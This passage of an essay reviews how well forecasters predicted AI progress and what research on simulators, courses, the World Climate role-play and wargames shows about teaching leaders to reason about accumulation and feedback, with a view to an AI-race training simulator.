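| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
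| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

They were close on two of the tests, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by half and expected three times as much public worry as there was.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development that Lifland co-wrote, made a similar mistake about software repairs. It predicted a best score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Todd reckons that events overall have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts around. Elon Musk was less accurate. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

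Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also overestimated some progress outside AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Forecasters seem to overestimate the speed of progress when it depends on building plants or changing public opinion, and underestimate it when it depends on software, though AI revenue is an odd exception.

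Some older forecasts also held up. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts about right overall.

### Growth bias or reasonable uncertainty?

Forecasters can underestimate the speed of AI progress in at least two ways. They can extend a curve as if it were a straight line, which is the bias, or they can extend it correctly, only for it to steepen later.

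Todd admits making the first mistake. He was slow to see that, on a steady exponential trend, a test score's rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. The score was already 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

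The revenue forecasters mostly made the second error. Many explained that they were multiplying by two or three a year, which is the right kind of arithmetic. Their starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue had grown 4.8-fold.

Ajeya Cotra is an even clearer example of an expert underestimating AI progress. Cotra works at METR, which measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, in hours of a human expert's time. In January 2026 the best model could complete five-hour tasks about half the time. The trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised that to 24 in case growth was speeding up. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities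 again* (2026), Cotra revised the year-end forecast to more than 100 hours. The original forecast was too low even though it didn't assume linear growth. By August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that progress across ten other predictions was 30 to 50 per cent faster than Cotra had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead and video and event planning roughly on schedule.

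The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a test for the bias. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 survey, which asked about METR's stricter measure, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. That length was 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. If it instead grew by the same number of hours each month, it would get there in autumn 2028. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

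So growth bias would explain the superforecasters' answer, but the experts' answer is later than growth bias alone would produce. The experts must have expected progress to slow, or METR to run out of tasks long enough to test new models, which Cotra thinks is a real problem. This is suggestive at most, because medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other. A new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

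The panel's reasons for doubting that AI would solve a Millennium problem also look more like ordinary disagreement than errors in arithmetic. Doubters noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that success on contest problems with known answers is a poor guide to original work. Some also noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years, which partly explains their low forecasts for 2027. These arguments were sensible but turned out to be wrong about the mathematics.

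Bias should also make people revise in the same direction each time, because each new figure comes in above their straight-line forecast. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks when named forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas. All but one of those who changed their date during 2025 moved it later, but between January and April 2026 all of them moved it earlier. This reversal looks like people reacting to news, perhaps too strongly.

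Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. The spring 2026 panel gave a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it comes this century. The panel defined AGI as AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But half the people in the AI Digest's 2025 survey expected AI to meet an even harder standard by 2030, doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. Past accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement, because people with early and late dates scored about the same in that survey, and short-range accuracy had almost no connection with views on long-term risk in the 2022 tournament.

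Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were the main group to predict progress too early, and only by a little. What they promised in six months took six to 18 months. They see unreleased models before anyone else does, but they also have investors to impress, so their public forecasts are an imperfect guide to what they believe. Even so, they probably have the least need for a simulator to teach them that AI is moving quickly. Ministers and senior officials seldom make forecasts precise enough to score. If their instincts are closer to the public's, whose median forecast for eight-hour tasks was ten years behind the trend, they have much more to gain from a simulator.

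## Does practice in a simulator correct the mistakes?

Repeating a decision in a simulator might correct the errors of the beer players and the MIT students, and practice has sometimes helped a great deal. But in one experiment where people got more practice than in many others, the most important error persisted after each person had completed five long runs.

### Fifty simulated years

In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992), 122 students, mostly MBA students at MIT, each launched a new product in a simulated market. Every quarter for ten simulated years, they set a price and a target for factory capacity, and new capacity took about a year to arrive. Buyers recommended the product, so sales grew faster and faster. Once most of the people who wanted the product had it, sales fell to the level of replacement purchases. A simulated competitor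 launched at the same time and followed simple rules.

Each student was to play five times, for a total of fifty simulated years. Between runs, Paich and Sterman varied how strongly recommendations drove sales and how long the product lasted. Stronger recommendations make a stronger reinforcing loop, so sales peak higher and collapse sooner. A longer-lasting product makes the collapse deeper, because few people need a replacement. Students had no time limit, could graph any of the figures on the screen, and earned bonus marks for profit.

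Paich and Sterman compared the students with a crude rule. It targeted half the market, projected sales at their latest growth rate, adjusted for unfilled orders, and priced the product at cost plus 25 per cent. The rule did not account for the way markets fill up, but it still made more money than the student in 492 of 565 runs.

One student's notes from a first run in the hardest market show how this happened. He built capacity to 500,000 units and vowed never to add more. He then built to a million and vowed "never to add again", did the same at 1.5 million, and went to five million. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million, but his capacity kept arriving afterwards and reached 3.7 million just as orders hit their low point. He wrote "fire the CEO" when his losses reached $475 million.

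Practice raised profits. The average student made 13 per cent of the rule's profit on the first run and 63 per cent on the fifth, though the gains had stopped by the fourth. Only 17 per cent of students beat the rule on their last attempt.

Practice did not make students better at handling strong feedback. In the market with the strongest feedback, they lost $121 million on average while the rule earned $229 million. In the market with the weakest, they earned $605 million and the rule $922 million. If students had come to understand the feedback loops, the difference between markets in how well they did relative to the rule should have shrunk from run to run, but Paich and Sterman found no sign that it did. Scores varied so much between players that the study could have missed a small improvement.

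The students' decisions suggest that they instead learned roughly where sales would settle, because the potential market was the same size in every run. On later runs they built towards that level early and paid less attention to incoming orders. This habit improved their average, but it would be useless for a different product. An AI executive who practised on a simulator with fixed numbers might similarly learn that demand for computing levels off in year six, which would be worse than learning nothing if real demand turned out differently.

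Slow or vague feedback doesn't explain the result, since players saw accurate outcomes after every decision. They also kept logs evaluating their strategies, and these logs counted towards their grade. Paich and Sterman concluded that people need a way to represent feedback, such as diagrams of the loops, as well as the chance to act and see what happens.

### A simulator that did help

The climate simulator in *Experience in a Climate Microworld* (Kumar and Dutt, 2018) is much simpler. It has one stock, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, with one inflow and one outflow. The player sets emissions and absorption every five years and tries to keep the concentration on a target path for a century.

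Varun Dutt and Cleotilde Gonzalez had already used this simulator in 2012. Some participants practised on it before taking a paper test, in which they sketched the emissions and absorption that would produce a given path of concentration. They made fewer errors than participants who hadn't practised. But the test used the same problem they had just practised, so they might have remembered the answer without learning the principle.

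Kumar and Dutt tested this by changing the problems. They divided 100 students at a technical institute in India into four groups of 25. Two groups played two rounds in the simulator, and the other two played Tetris for the same length of time. One simulator group practised on two paths of rising carbon dioxide, and the other on blood glucose and room temperature, which follow the same arithmetic. Each simulator group then sketched answers to two problems, one familiar from practice and one new, and a Tetris group answered the same two.

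Kumar and Dutt counted how many students copied the shape of the concentration curve, which is called the correlation heuristic, and how many violated mass balance by drawing flows that couldn't produce the required path.

| Practice in the simulator | Test on paper | Mass-balance errors, Tetris → simulator | Correlation heuristic, Tetris → simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rising CO₂ paths | Rising CO₂ (familiar) | 84% → 48% | 56% → 28% |
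| Two rising CO₂ paths | Falling CO₂ (new) | 76% → 40% | 76% → 32% |
| Glucose and temperature | Temperature (familiar) | 92% → 20% | 96% → 24% |
| Glucose and temperature | Rising CO₂ (new) | 88% → 24% | 92% → 44% |

The simulator groups did better in every comparison, and nearly as well on new problems as on familiar ones. This is fairly good evidence that they learned something general about stocks.

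The exact sizes of these effects are less trustworthy. The Tetris groups in the two halves of the experiment got the same rising CO₂ problem and had no training for it, yet 56 per cent of one group relied on the correlation heuristic, against 92 per cent of the other. Chance can produce gaps like that in groups of 25, and the other problem on the test may have contributed. A single drop of 30 or 40 points is therefore weak evidence, but a drop in all eight comparisons is much stronger evidence.

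The test also came straight after the practice, and its format was similar to the simulator's. All the students were between 18 and 26 and studied scientific or technical subjects. Kumar and Dutt ask whether people learned about the climate or just how to use the tool. The experiment can't show whether a 55-year-old minister would remember the lesson a month later, or would notice that undiscovered software flaws accumulate in the same way.

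In a second experiment, a single round of practice made little difference. The 90 students played either one round with a smooth target path, one round with a more complicated path, or Tetris, and then all sketched the falling CO₂ problem. The mass-balance error rate was 83 per cent in each simulator group and 90 per cent in the Tetris group, a difference that could easily be chance. Use of the correlation heuristic didn't decline reliably either. Kumar and Dutt suspect that one round was too few. But the students in the first experiment had also practised on two different problems, so variety may have mattered as much as repetition.

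In the third experiment, 30 students could use the simulator while they sketched their answers, and 30 others did not have it. The students with the simulator ran it three times on average. Their mass-balance error rate was 43 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the others, and 30 per cent of them relied on the correlation heuristic, compared with 60 per cent of the others.

This suggests that a leader might not need trained intuition if someone can open a model during the meeting. That would be cheaper than a training programme, and the benefit wouldn't wear off. But someone in the room would have to recognise that the question is about a stock, which people tend to miss.

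### Courses and forecasting prompts

A simulator should also beat simpler ways of teaching the same thing, or it isn't worth building. The obvious alternative is a course.

In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman tested students partway through his introductory course at MIT. They had already had two 80-minute classes devoted to stocks and flows, along with reading and one assignment on the topic. On the department store drawing task, 25 per cent of them gave wrong answers, compared with 46 per cent of an earlier class tested on its first day. Of all students, 13 per cent used the correlation heuristic, compared with 33 per cent in the earlier class.

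The lessons helped most with flows that changed in a straight line, where errors dropped from 46 to 15 per cent. On curved flows, 41 per cent of students still answered incorrectly. The study compared classes from two different years, not randomly assigned groups, though the students had similar backgrounds and the same teacher.

Sterman also asked who had played the Beer Game, which incoming MBA students play during orientation. Having played it a year or so earlier made no measurable difference to the scores. About nine in ten of the students who took both tests had played, so there were few non-players for comparison, and the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a single afternoon of play will change how people reason.

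Other courses have had mixed results. Sterman reviews three experiments by Pala and Vennix, who tested students before and after system dynamics courses. Scores improved on one task, got worse on another and didn't change significantly on the third.

The best-controlled course study comes from India. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* (Choudhary, Rao and Dutt, 2023) followed 90 students who had applied for a course on modelling social systems. A computer chose 45 of them at random to take the course, which lasted 42 hours over five months. The two groups started out equally bad at the department store questions, with fewer than one in five able to say when the store was emptiest. On the later drawing problems, the students who took the course got 64 per cent right and the others 27 per cent.

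The gap was widest at the end of the course, when 62 per cent of the trained students and 13 per cent of the untrained ones drew the right shape on the last and hardest problem. The researchers did not test them again, so we don't know how much they had forgotten a year later. The rejected students may also have had less reason to try.

No one has compared these courses with Kumar and Dutt's simulator on the same test, so we don't know which works better. A minister could more easily find time for two rounds in a simulator than for 42 hours of lessons. But the courses changed how students handled fairly hard problems, while the simulator has shown an effect only on problems much like its own.

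A much smaller intervention is to ask people for a forecast before they decide. In the second experiment of *Understanding patterns of accumulation* (Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu, 2024), 545 people saw graphs of two running totals that had reached the same height after 20 weeks. For example, one line might be steepening while the other flattened out. Some people judged which of two countries would reach herd immunity first, and others chose which of two videos to advertise if the aim was for it to go viral. The right answer was the line rising faster at the end.

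Some participants were asked to estimate where each line would be in week 25 before choosing. On the vaccination question, they chose correctly more often than people who got no prompt. When the choice was between a straight line and a flattening one, 84 per cent of them chose correctly, compared with 52 per cent of people who got no prompt. The improvement on the video question was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. Asking people to read the week 19 value, which was already on the graph, didn't help with either question.

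Of the 42 people who had to extend a steepening vaccination curve, only 19 put their estimate in the right quarter of the scale. Even so, thinking about where the line was going seems to have been enough to draw their attention to its slope.

A chief executive could easily use this prompt in a meeting by asking everyone to write down next year's figure before discussing what to do. But it addresses a narrower mistake than the simulators do. The graphs had no outflow and already showed the total, so participants never had to work out a stock from its flows. They also answered questions about graphs they had just studied, so the prompt was an aid to one decision, and nobody tested whether it taught them anything lasting.

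### Higher scores without understanding

Paich and Sterman's players made more money without getting better at managing strong feedback. Psychologists had seen a more extreme case of this in simpler tasks. *Overcoming the Learning Barriers of Management Flight Simulators* (Young, Wang and Yang, 1994) describes a series of experiments by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent in which people learned to control a small simulated system. Practice improved their control but not their answers to written questions about the system, while verbal instruction improved only their answers. Overall, people who controlled the system well tended to give worse answers.

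Young and colleagues attribute this to the shortcuts players use. A player can remember which decision worked in which situation and repeat it, make small corrections whenever the score drifts off target, or rely on a forecast from previous runs. Each of these can raise a score without the player understanding how the system works. Designers of simulators hope players will do the harder work of building a mental picture of how the parts affect one another, using it to predict what a decision will do, and revising it when the prediction fails.

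Suppose a simulator of an AI race gives its best scores to companies that test each model for eight weeks. A player could find this out by trial and error and score well without knowing why eight weeks is right. If the company then starts writing code twice as fast, flaws enter its software faster too, and eight weeks may no longer be enough. A player who understood how flaws accumulate could work out that testing must increase, but one who had only found the number would have to start guessing again, and a real company doesn't get repeated attempts.

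Scores in any training simulator are therefore poor evidence of learning. Players who match situations to decisions they remember are building the kind of recognition Kahneman and Klein describe, which will work poorly when something important changes.

### Diagrams, hints and debriefs

Designers have tried to close the gap with transparent simulators, which show players the model's variables and the links between them.

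Young and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with business simulators. In one, students got a diagram of the feedback loops and an assignment with specific questions, such as why more hiring had led to higher staff turnover. Their decisions and understanding of the system both improved. In the other, the researchers compared three screen layouts. Students whose screen looked like a diagram of the loops did best on both measures, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

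Langley (1995), in *Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment*, tested what happens when players stop getting help. In the study, 64 management students played an oil producer over 25 simulated years, six times, with conditions that changed from run to run. Everyone saw their results. For the first three runs, some students could also open screens that explained how the market worked, some got advice on how to decide, and some got both. Psychologists call this help cognitive feedback because it explains the task as well as reporting the score.

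The students with help did better in the first three runs. Langley then took the help away, and by the sixth run the students who had never received it had caught up. Those who had seen explanations of the market roughly kept the level they had reached, while those who had only received advice on decisions got worse. This was a pilot with about 16 students in each group, so the difference between the two kinds of help is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the benefits of explanations last longer than those of advice on decisions.

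The help may also have failed because students hardly used it. They spent an average of seven minutes on the help screens during the first run, which took 80 minutes, and less than a minute and a half during the third run. A busy executive would probably not spend longer on them.

A debrief makes it harder to skip the explanation, because an instructor leads it. *Teaching the dynamics of the growth of a business venture* (Capelo, Pereira and Dias, 2021) compared two classes at a Lisbon business school, with 45 students in total, who ran an energy company for ten simulated years. One class played three times in a row with an ordinary screen. The other had a lecture on how to read diagrams of the model, then played with the diagrams shown on screen. After the first run, an instructor spent 40 minutes taking this class through the model's variables and links. After the second, the class spent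 an hour discussing how those variables and links produced the company's behaviour.

On the first run the two classes did equally badly, so the diagrams alone made no difference. After the first debrief, the transparent class scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the ordinary class 0.15. After the second debrief, the scores were 0.46 and 0.18.

This is the most encouraging result for simulators that come with a good teacher, but it has two weaknesses. First, the debriefed class had well over an hour and a half of extra teaching, some of it about how to succeed in that particular game, which very likely helped. Second, understanding was measured by the decisions students made in the game, such as how much staff time they gave to finding partners, so a student who remembered the instructor's advice could score as well as one who understood the company. The study didn't test students on a new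 problem, which could have separated the two.

The earlier studies that Capelo and colleagues review had roughly similar results. Kopainsky and Alessi found in 2015 that a more transparent simulator improved people's understanding of the model but not their performance, whereas practice improved the performance of Paich and Sterman's players but not their understanding. Qudrat-Ullah found in 2014 that discussions generally improved both understanding and performance, but that people who had only a discussion beforehand did poorly. This may be because an explanation means little to people who haven't yet seen what it explains. It suggests giving leaders a first run in which they fail, then the discussion, then another run. Cutting the discussion to save time would remove the part that seems to teach the most.

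### Simulation games in general

Simulators of stocks and delays are a small part of a large field. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (2011), Traci Sitzmann combined results from 65 samples, with about 6,500 trainees learning many different subjects, to compare people taught with simulation games to people who had other instruction or none.

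Trainees who played games knew more facts afterwards than the comparison group, by 0.28 standard deviations, and were better at applying them, by 0.37. An advantage of 0.28 puts the average player ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. When researchers tested people again later, the advantage was 0.22. The largest effect, 0.52, was on trainees' confidence that they could do the task. Raising confidence more than knowledge has both benefits and risks when the trainees are people who decide how fast to build AI.

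These figures are probably too high, because Sitzmann found strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency for studies with disappointing results to stay unpublished. Games worked better as a supplement to other teaching than on their own, and trainees learned less from them than from other methods that kept people actively involved. A minister may therefore learn as much about accumulation from an afternoon of stock problems with a good tutor as from an afternoon in a simulator.

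## What did a climate negotiation game with a model behind it change?

Paich and Sterman's students and the players of Kumar and Dutt's climate simulator worked alone at a computer, with no human rivals to persuade or distrust. In World Climate, a role-play of the United Nations climate talks, people on different sides bargain over emissions, and a scientific model then calculates how their agreement would affect the climate.

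World Climate is a close precedent for a simulation of an AI race. In both, each party is tempted to let the others hold back, and the harm comes long after the decision. Researchers have surveyed World Climate's players since 2015, so there is a good deal of evidence about it.

### How a session runs

The facilitator plays a UN leader and splits the participants into six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each delegation reads a two-page memo on its negotiating goals, public opinion at home and the climate risks it faces.

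Delegations try to agree on a deal that would keep warming in 2100 well below 2°C. Each delegation chooses the year its emissions stop growing, the year they start to fall and how fast they fall. It also decides how hard to fight deforestation and how much to pay into, or ask from, a shared climate fund.

After the bargaining, one person from each delegation gives a short speech, and the facilitator enters the pledges into a computer model called C-ROADS. The model tracks how much carbon is in the air, plants, soil and four layers of ocean. It takes about a second to calculate temperatures and sea levels to the end of the century.

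Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, report that in their experience the first round of pledges has never been enough and often leads to about 3.3°C of warming. In many sessions the pledges make global emissions peak between 2030 and 2040 and then decline slightly. The graph shows carbon dioxide in the atmosphere still rising, although many players expect it to decline too.

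They ask why, and the facilitator explains accumulation, often with a bathtub analogy. The delegations then negotiate again, and a third time if time allows, before a closing debrief. The session takes one and a half to three hours. Research on debriefs favours this order of failing, hearing the explanation and trying again.

Players' first offers often resemble the pledges that governments made under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Amateurs in these roles may feel some of the pressures that real diplomats feel, but they may simply be following memos that give them the diplomats' positions.

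### What players learned and what they felt

Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed players shortly before and after 39 sessions in eight countries, with groups ranging from a New Jersey middle school to an executive MBA class at MIT. Of the 2,042 participants, 858 were new to the game and answered enough of both surveys for their responses to be usable.

| Survey measure | Before | After | Effect size (d) |
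|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that human activity causes climate change | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Understands how CO₂ accumulates | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Expects particular impacts, such as stronger storms (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Urgency (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intent to act (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The effect size d is the gain divided by the typical spread of people's scores. Rooney-Varga and colleagues call the improvement on accumulation large, though on the scale they cite, 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium. An extra 17 people in every hundred answering correctly is still a respectable result for one session. But half the players got the question wrong soon after a facilitator had explained the point using a treaty the players had written.

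Urgency combined feelings such as worry, guilt, fear and anger. "I was surprised how angry I became," one undergraduate wrote. Hope included feeling able to make a difference.

Players' feelings predicted what they said they would do next better than their gains in knowledge did. Players whose sense of urgency rose most also tended to report the biggest rise in intent to act, such as by cutting their own emissions or taking political action (a standardised coefficient of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hope had a weaker link with intent (0.19), and gains in knowledge did not predict intent once the analysis accounted for feelings. Players who learned more about the impacts of climate change did tend to feel more urgency, so this knowledge may have increased intent indirectly. Learning how carbon dioxide accumulates had no detectable link with either urgency or intent.

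There are two reasons to treat this finding with caution. The survey scored the accumulation question only as right or wrong, and such a crude measure tends to hide real links. The same questionnaire also measured feelings and intentions, so a player who left the game stirred up would probably have rated both higher. Even so, a game can clearly raise people's motivation while leaving many of them with the wrong picture of the system.

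With climate change this may not matter much. Almost anyone who feels more urgency will want lower emissions, which help whether or not that person understands the bathtub. Urgency about AI can lead to opposite choices. An executive alarmed by a game might decide to test models for longer, or might decide to beat the rival who caused the alarm. If the executive misunderstands the race, the added motivation could lead to the behaviour the game was supposed to prevent.

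### Could something other than the game explain the gains?

People who sign up for a climate game may already be inclined to care, so Rooney-Varga and colleagues looked separately at the 44 per cent of participants who had to attend as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change. These participants' gains were similar to everyone else's.

The results also held up when the researchers left out sessions where few people completed the surveys. Those who completed both surveys were somewhat better educated than those who dropped out, and started with a stronger intent to act.

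Politics made less difference than one might expect. Among the American players, 40 per cent opposed government regulation of the free market, a view that often goes with doubts about climate change. Before the game, 30 per cent of them answered correctly on accumulation, against 50 per cent of those who favoured regulation. Afterwards the figures were 52 and 64 per cent. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups after the game, but they used a very strict threshold because they ran 104 tests, and a 12-point gap is not negligible. It is safer to conclude that opponents of regulation gained at least as much as its supporters.

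The study still had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the negotiation, the model or the facilitator's short talk about bathtubs produced the gains, or whether a good lecture would have done as well. Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge that taking the first survey may itself have primed people to notice the answers. Members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions, although players with other facilitators gained about as much on everything except hope.

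The third of players who began with the least urgency improved the most (d = 0.86), while the third who began with the most declined slightly. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since people near the top of a scale can't rise much. But people selected for unusually low scores tend to score closer to average the next time anyway, and people selected for high scores tend to drop. This effect probably explains some of the improvement among the least concerned players.

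### The simulator without the negotiators

A later experiment had a comparison group but tested only the software. It used En-ROADS, a sister model of C-ROADS in which users adjust policies such as carbon prices, subsidies and energy efficiency and see the effect on warming. *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the…* reports that researchers randomly assigned 249 students at the University of Hagen, a German distance-learning university, to four groups. Three groups had eight minutes to find a way to limit warming to 1.5°C in En-ROADS, each with a different amount of guidance. The fourth spent eight minutes looking at screenshots of the starting point and of one solution.

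Those who used the simulator felt better able to judge climate policies. But their sense of urgency, concern about climate change and motivation to act did not differ from the screenshot group's. The experiment could have missed small effects, and eight minutes is very little. Still, the result suggests that the software alone doesn't produce the feelings that were associated with intent in World Climate.

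The students' opinions of particular policies did change, not always for the better. Compared with the screenshot group, they rated energy efficiency as less effective and a breakthrough in new zero-carbon energy as more effective. They were also more likely to name removing carbon dioxide from the air as the strongest option, although current technology can remove only small amounts. The researchers suspect that the students saw each policy make little difference and concluded that something else must be the answer.

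Leaders who used En-ROADS with a facilitator seem to have learned nearly the opposite. According to MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026), they became better at recognising that research into new zero-carbon technologies has a low impact and that efficient buildings have a high one. The two studies asked different questions of different people, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it is real, it is a strong reason not to give ministers an AI simulator without a facilitator.

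A story can affect players' emotions without any negotiation. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* compared a choose-your-own-story game about the climate with a placebo game, and found that the climate game left British players more empathetic, but also sadder, more anxious and more helpless. World Climate's players became more hopeful as well as more worried, perhaps because they got a second chance to fix their treaty. Even the people who build these tools don't yet know which features produce which effects. In *Designing for impact*, Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman (2026) leave for future research the hypothesis that a rigorous, usable model improves learning and action through facilitated sessions.

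### Months later, and among politicians

En-ROADS has its own role-play, the Climate Action Simulation, in which delegations represent interests instead of countries. *The Climate Action Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2020) describes delegations that include fossil fuel and nuclear suppliers, renewable energy companies, farmers and landowners, and climate activists. The facilitator gives the fossil fuel delegation sweets, which represent its wealth and can be used in bargaining, and gives the activists paper and markers for a protest.

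The model includes delays that players tend to overlook. A coal plant takes about six years to build and then runs for about thirty, unless a policy closes it early or makes it too expensive to run.

The effects of this game seem to last. In *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 1,246 participants and found that gains in knowledge and engagement persisted over six months. Climate Interactive, which develops the model with MIT, reports in its summary, *New Study* (2025), that many participants also took real-world actions that they credited to the game. A six-month follow-up is much better evidence than a survey on the day. But participants judged for themselves what caused their actions, and people who found a game memorable are more likely to answer questions about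 it half a year later.

The developers have also reached leaders, whom studies of stocks and delays have rarely tested. MIT Sloan reports that about 25,000 leaders have used the models through an MIT programme. The 2026 study covered 949 decision-makers in 37 facilitated sessions, including members of the US Congress, mayors and senior executives. About 32 per cent, or roughly 300 people, completed both surveys. They understood the solutions better afterwards and felt more able to contribute, and many said they had taken or planned steps such as moving investments towards clean energy. A quarter of those interviewed said that dealing with other participants had shaped what they learned or planned to do.

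Whether any of this changed a political decision is much less clear. More than 120 members of Congress had taken part by 2022, and *Can interactive simulation impact what policymakers say and do on climate?* describes a plan to compare their speeches, social media posts and legislative work in the year before and the year after a workshop. A year later, *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?* reported a preliminary result that policymakers had adopted a more positive tone about climate change and more sophisticated vocabulary.

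A change in members' tone doesn't mean their votes changed. The new tone could also have come from an election or a new bill, and only a comparison with similar members who didn't take part could rule that out. The most concrete outcome in the same abstract is a $100 million clean technology fund, which was only an interviewee's plan.

Even this is more than most climate games can offer. In a pilot randomised controlled trial comparing the MaTerre180’ participatory tool with another intervention, Teran-Escobar, Becu and colleagues (2024) note that most evaluations of such games look at knowledge but not behaviour.

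Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026), in *ClimarisQ*, evaluated their own game, in which a player must keep the environment, the budget and public approval from reaching zero. In what they present as an exploratory survey, they questioned 77 volunteers, only after play and without a comparison group. The volunteers rated the scientific content about 4.4 out of 5, but most said the game had not substantially changed their everyday lives. Executives might well rate an AI race game similarly, which would show that they enjoyed it and found it credible, but not that it had improved their judgement.

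### Where the likeness to AI ends

When a delegation's expectations conflict with C-ROADS's projections, the delegation is almost certainly wrong. The model closely reproduces climate records going back to 1850, and its projections match those of much larger climate models. Players can change its assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but no setting lets the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere fall while more is added than removed. Players who are surprised by the first-round results are therefore learning something true.

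AI competition has no comparable record. Suppose that in a simulator, a company that added two months of testing lost its lead within a year. An executive who disagreed with that result might be right, and the group could spend the debrief arguing about the model instead of learning from it. A simulator could correct players' intuitions the way C-ROADS does for only some parts of an AI race, such as the arithmetic of accumulation.

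C-ROADS also avoids the hardest problem, modelling human behaviour, because the players decide what to promise and the model calculates only the physical result. An AI simulator would have to include much more behaviour, such as how quickly a rival copies a new method or how customers react to an accident. En-ROADS is closer to that, because it uses rules of thumb for how people and organisations make choices with limited information. But those rules can be based on long experience of building power plants, while AI developers have only a few years of experience with their products.

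World Climate's players also have a target that governments had already agreed on, and the model projects the future as if every delegation kept its word. Rival AI developers have no agreed limit, and each has good reason to doubt that the others would respect one. A game that assumed developers kept every promise to slow down would leave out the suspicion that drives the race.

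## What do wargames teach, and how is that known?

Players in a wargame can break promises, hide what they are building and attack without warning, so a wargame includes the suspicion that World Climate leaves out. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to prepare officers for opponents who fight back. Few people seem to have tested players before and after a wargame, as World Climate's researchers did with theirs, and much of the case for wargames rests on stories about famous ones.

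### Playing to find out and playing to train

Organisers run analytic games to learn about a problem, such as how to supply a fleet during a Pacific war, and training games to help the players learn. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) makes this distinction, as does the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO's review of Pentagon wargaming, *Defense Analysis* (2023), covers only analytic games.

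An exercise for AI leaders would be a training game, which can succeed even if its scenario never happens, provided the players make better decisions afterwards. Analytic games are only indirect evidence that such an exercise would work, because they can succeed without teaching the players anything, provided the sponsor learns something true.

Training games have to fit a complicated conflict into class time, and their designers usually do this with strict rules. According to a War Room (2026) article from the US Army War College, the strict rules make the scenario less realistic and take up students' attention. The college's early games about China produced mixed results for this reason, and some of its seminars have since tried a looser tabletop exercise.

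Realism may matter less than one would think. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) describes a study he worked on in which 16 experts on crisis exercises agreed that clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing are important, but would not call realism essential. This is only expert opinion, though the simulator studies also found that much of the learning came from the debrief. I expect realism to matter more when players are meant to learn how one particular rival behaves.

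The best-known success of wargames as training is the US Navy's preparation for the Second World War. GAO notes that the Navy's games are considered instrumental to its victory in the Pacific. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said afterwards that officers had played out the war with Japan so often that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. Nimitz was recalling a war his side had won, and we can't know how the Navy would have done without the games. But the officers' repeated games against the same imagined opponent were much closer to the long practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary than the single afternoon a minister might spare.

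### The Sigma games on Vietnam

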